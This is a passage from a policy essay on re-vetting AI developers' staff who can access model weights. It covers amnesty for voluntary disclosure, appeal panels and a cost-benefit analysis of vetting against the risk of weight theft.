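A move to less sensitive work will look like a demotion unless the employee's pay and shares stay the same. Even then, many people will leave within a year, but on better terms and after the company has had time to transfer what they know.

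Paying a top-tier employee to leave can be good value when she and the company no longer trust each other. The company should end her access on the day they agree. It should also finish any open inquiry, which Truman's loyalty boards failed to do. The payment should not depend on her silence about safety problems. In 2024, OpenAI had to drop exit terms that put former staff's vested shares at risk if they criticised the company.

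The company can also prevent some adverse findings by allowing voluntary disclosure before the forms are due. For 30 days, say, staff could report a second job, a foreign payment or a suspicious approach, and the company would promise not to dismiss them for failing to report it sooner. One scientist quoted in the Baker and Hamilton report proposed a similar amnesty, with a reasonable administrative punishment, to find out what had happened to the missing drives.

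The promise should not cover copying protected files, and the company must tell staff that it doesn't bind prosecutors. The company may also have to restrict someone's access while it investigates what she has reported. A spy could abuse the promise by confessing to something small to look candid. It would still help an engineer who once took a stipend from a foreign university and now has someone pressing her for a favour in return.

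### Reasons, replies and appeals

The Code of Federal Regulations (5 CFR 1400.301) sets a useful minimum standard for decisions about national security positions. The agency must use records that are accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair, and must consider all available relevant information. It must then give the person its specific reasons, a chance to respond, and notice of any appeal rights, though the section doesn't itself create an appeal.

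A developer should create an appeal process. The employee could have ten working days to reply, and then appeal to a panel of three people who had no part in the decision, at least one of them from outside the company. Her access would stay restricted in the meantime. If the company has to protect a source, it can give her the substance of the allegation without saying where it came from, but the panel should see the full evidence. Appeals wouldn't take much time. If 17 of the 340 people received an adverse decision and all of them appealed, a panel that spent a day on each case would finish in 17 working days.

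The same rules have to apply to executives, including the deadline, the possible outcomes and the loss of access for refusing. Staff will judge the programme partly by this. The chief executive can help by completing the form first and telling everyone so. The company could also publish how many executives have finished their vetting, because staff will find out anyway if some still haven't after a year.

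### Whether re-vetting is worth the cost

A company can compare the cost of re-vetting with the loss it is trying to prevent. Suppose it vets the 340 people with sensitive access at $20,000 each, or $6.8 million in total. If vetting causes 3 per cent of them, about ten people, to leave, and each departure costs $10 million in delayed work and recruitment, the departures cost $102 million and the whole programme about $109 million.

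If a theft of the weights would cost $10 billion, re-vetting breaks even when it cuts the chance of theft by 1.1 percentage points ($109 million divided by $10 billion). All of these inputs are guesses, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Total cost | Cut in the chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $109 million | 1.1 points |
| 1% leave | $41 million | 0.4 points |
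| 10% leave | $347 million | 3.5 points |
| Each departure costs $50 million | $517 million | 5.2 points |
| Each check costs $100,000 | $136 million | 1.4 points |
| A theft costs $1 billion | $109 million | 10.9 points |
| A theft costs $100 billion | $109 million | 0.1 points |
| The company vets only 40 custodians | $13 million | 0.13 points |

Departures make up 94 per cent of the cost in the main example, so saving money on the checks is a false economy. Spending another $10,000 a person on faster decisions, better explanations and a proper appeal would cost the company $3.4 million, which it would recover by keeping a single engineer who would otherwise have left.

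Whether re-vetting can achieve the necessary cut in the chance of theft depends on how common agents are. Suppose that each agent among the 340 would have an even chance of stealing the weights if nobody vetted them. If one person in 5,000 is an agent, the chance of a theft is 3.3 per cent, and re-vetting has to prevent a third of thefts to break even. That would be difficult, given that vetting missed Prime four times. At one in 1,000, the chance is about 16 per cent, and re-vetting has to prevent only 7 per cent of thefts. At one in 50,000, the chance is only 0.3 per cent, and re-vetting would lose money even if it caught every agent.

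Other safeguards reduce the benefit of vetting. If one employee in 5,000 is an agent, and two-person control and a restricted interface cut an agent's chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent, the total risk of theft falls to about 0.7 per cent and vetting all 340 people no longer pays for itself. Vetting the 40 custodians may still be worthwhile, because foreign intelligence services have more reason to target them. With the same safeguards, re-vetting custodians would have to prevent about a third of thefts to pay for itself if one custodian in 1,000 is an agent, but only about 3 per cent if one in 100 is.

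The calculation leaves out stolen research ideas and sabotage, which would strengthen the case for re-vetting, and the effect on staff who stay but speak less freely, which would weaken it. The choice of $10 billion matters more than either omission. A developer that counts only its own lost sales may arrive at a much smaller number, but if the thief used the model for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Its directors should therefore decide whose losses to count before concluding that re-vetting costs too much.
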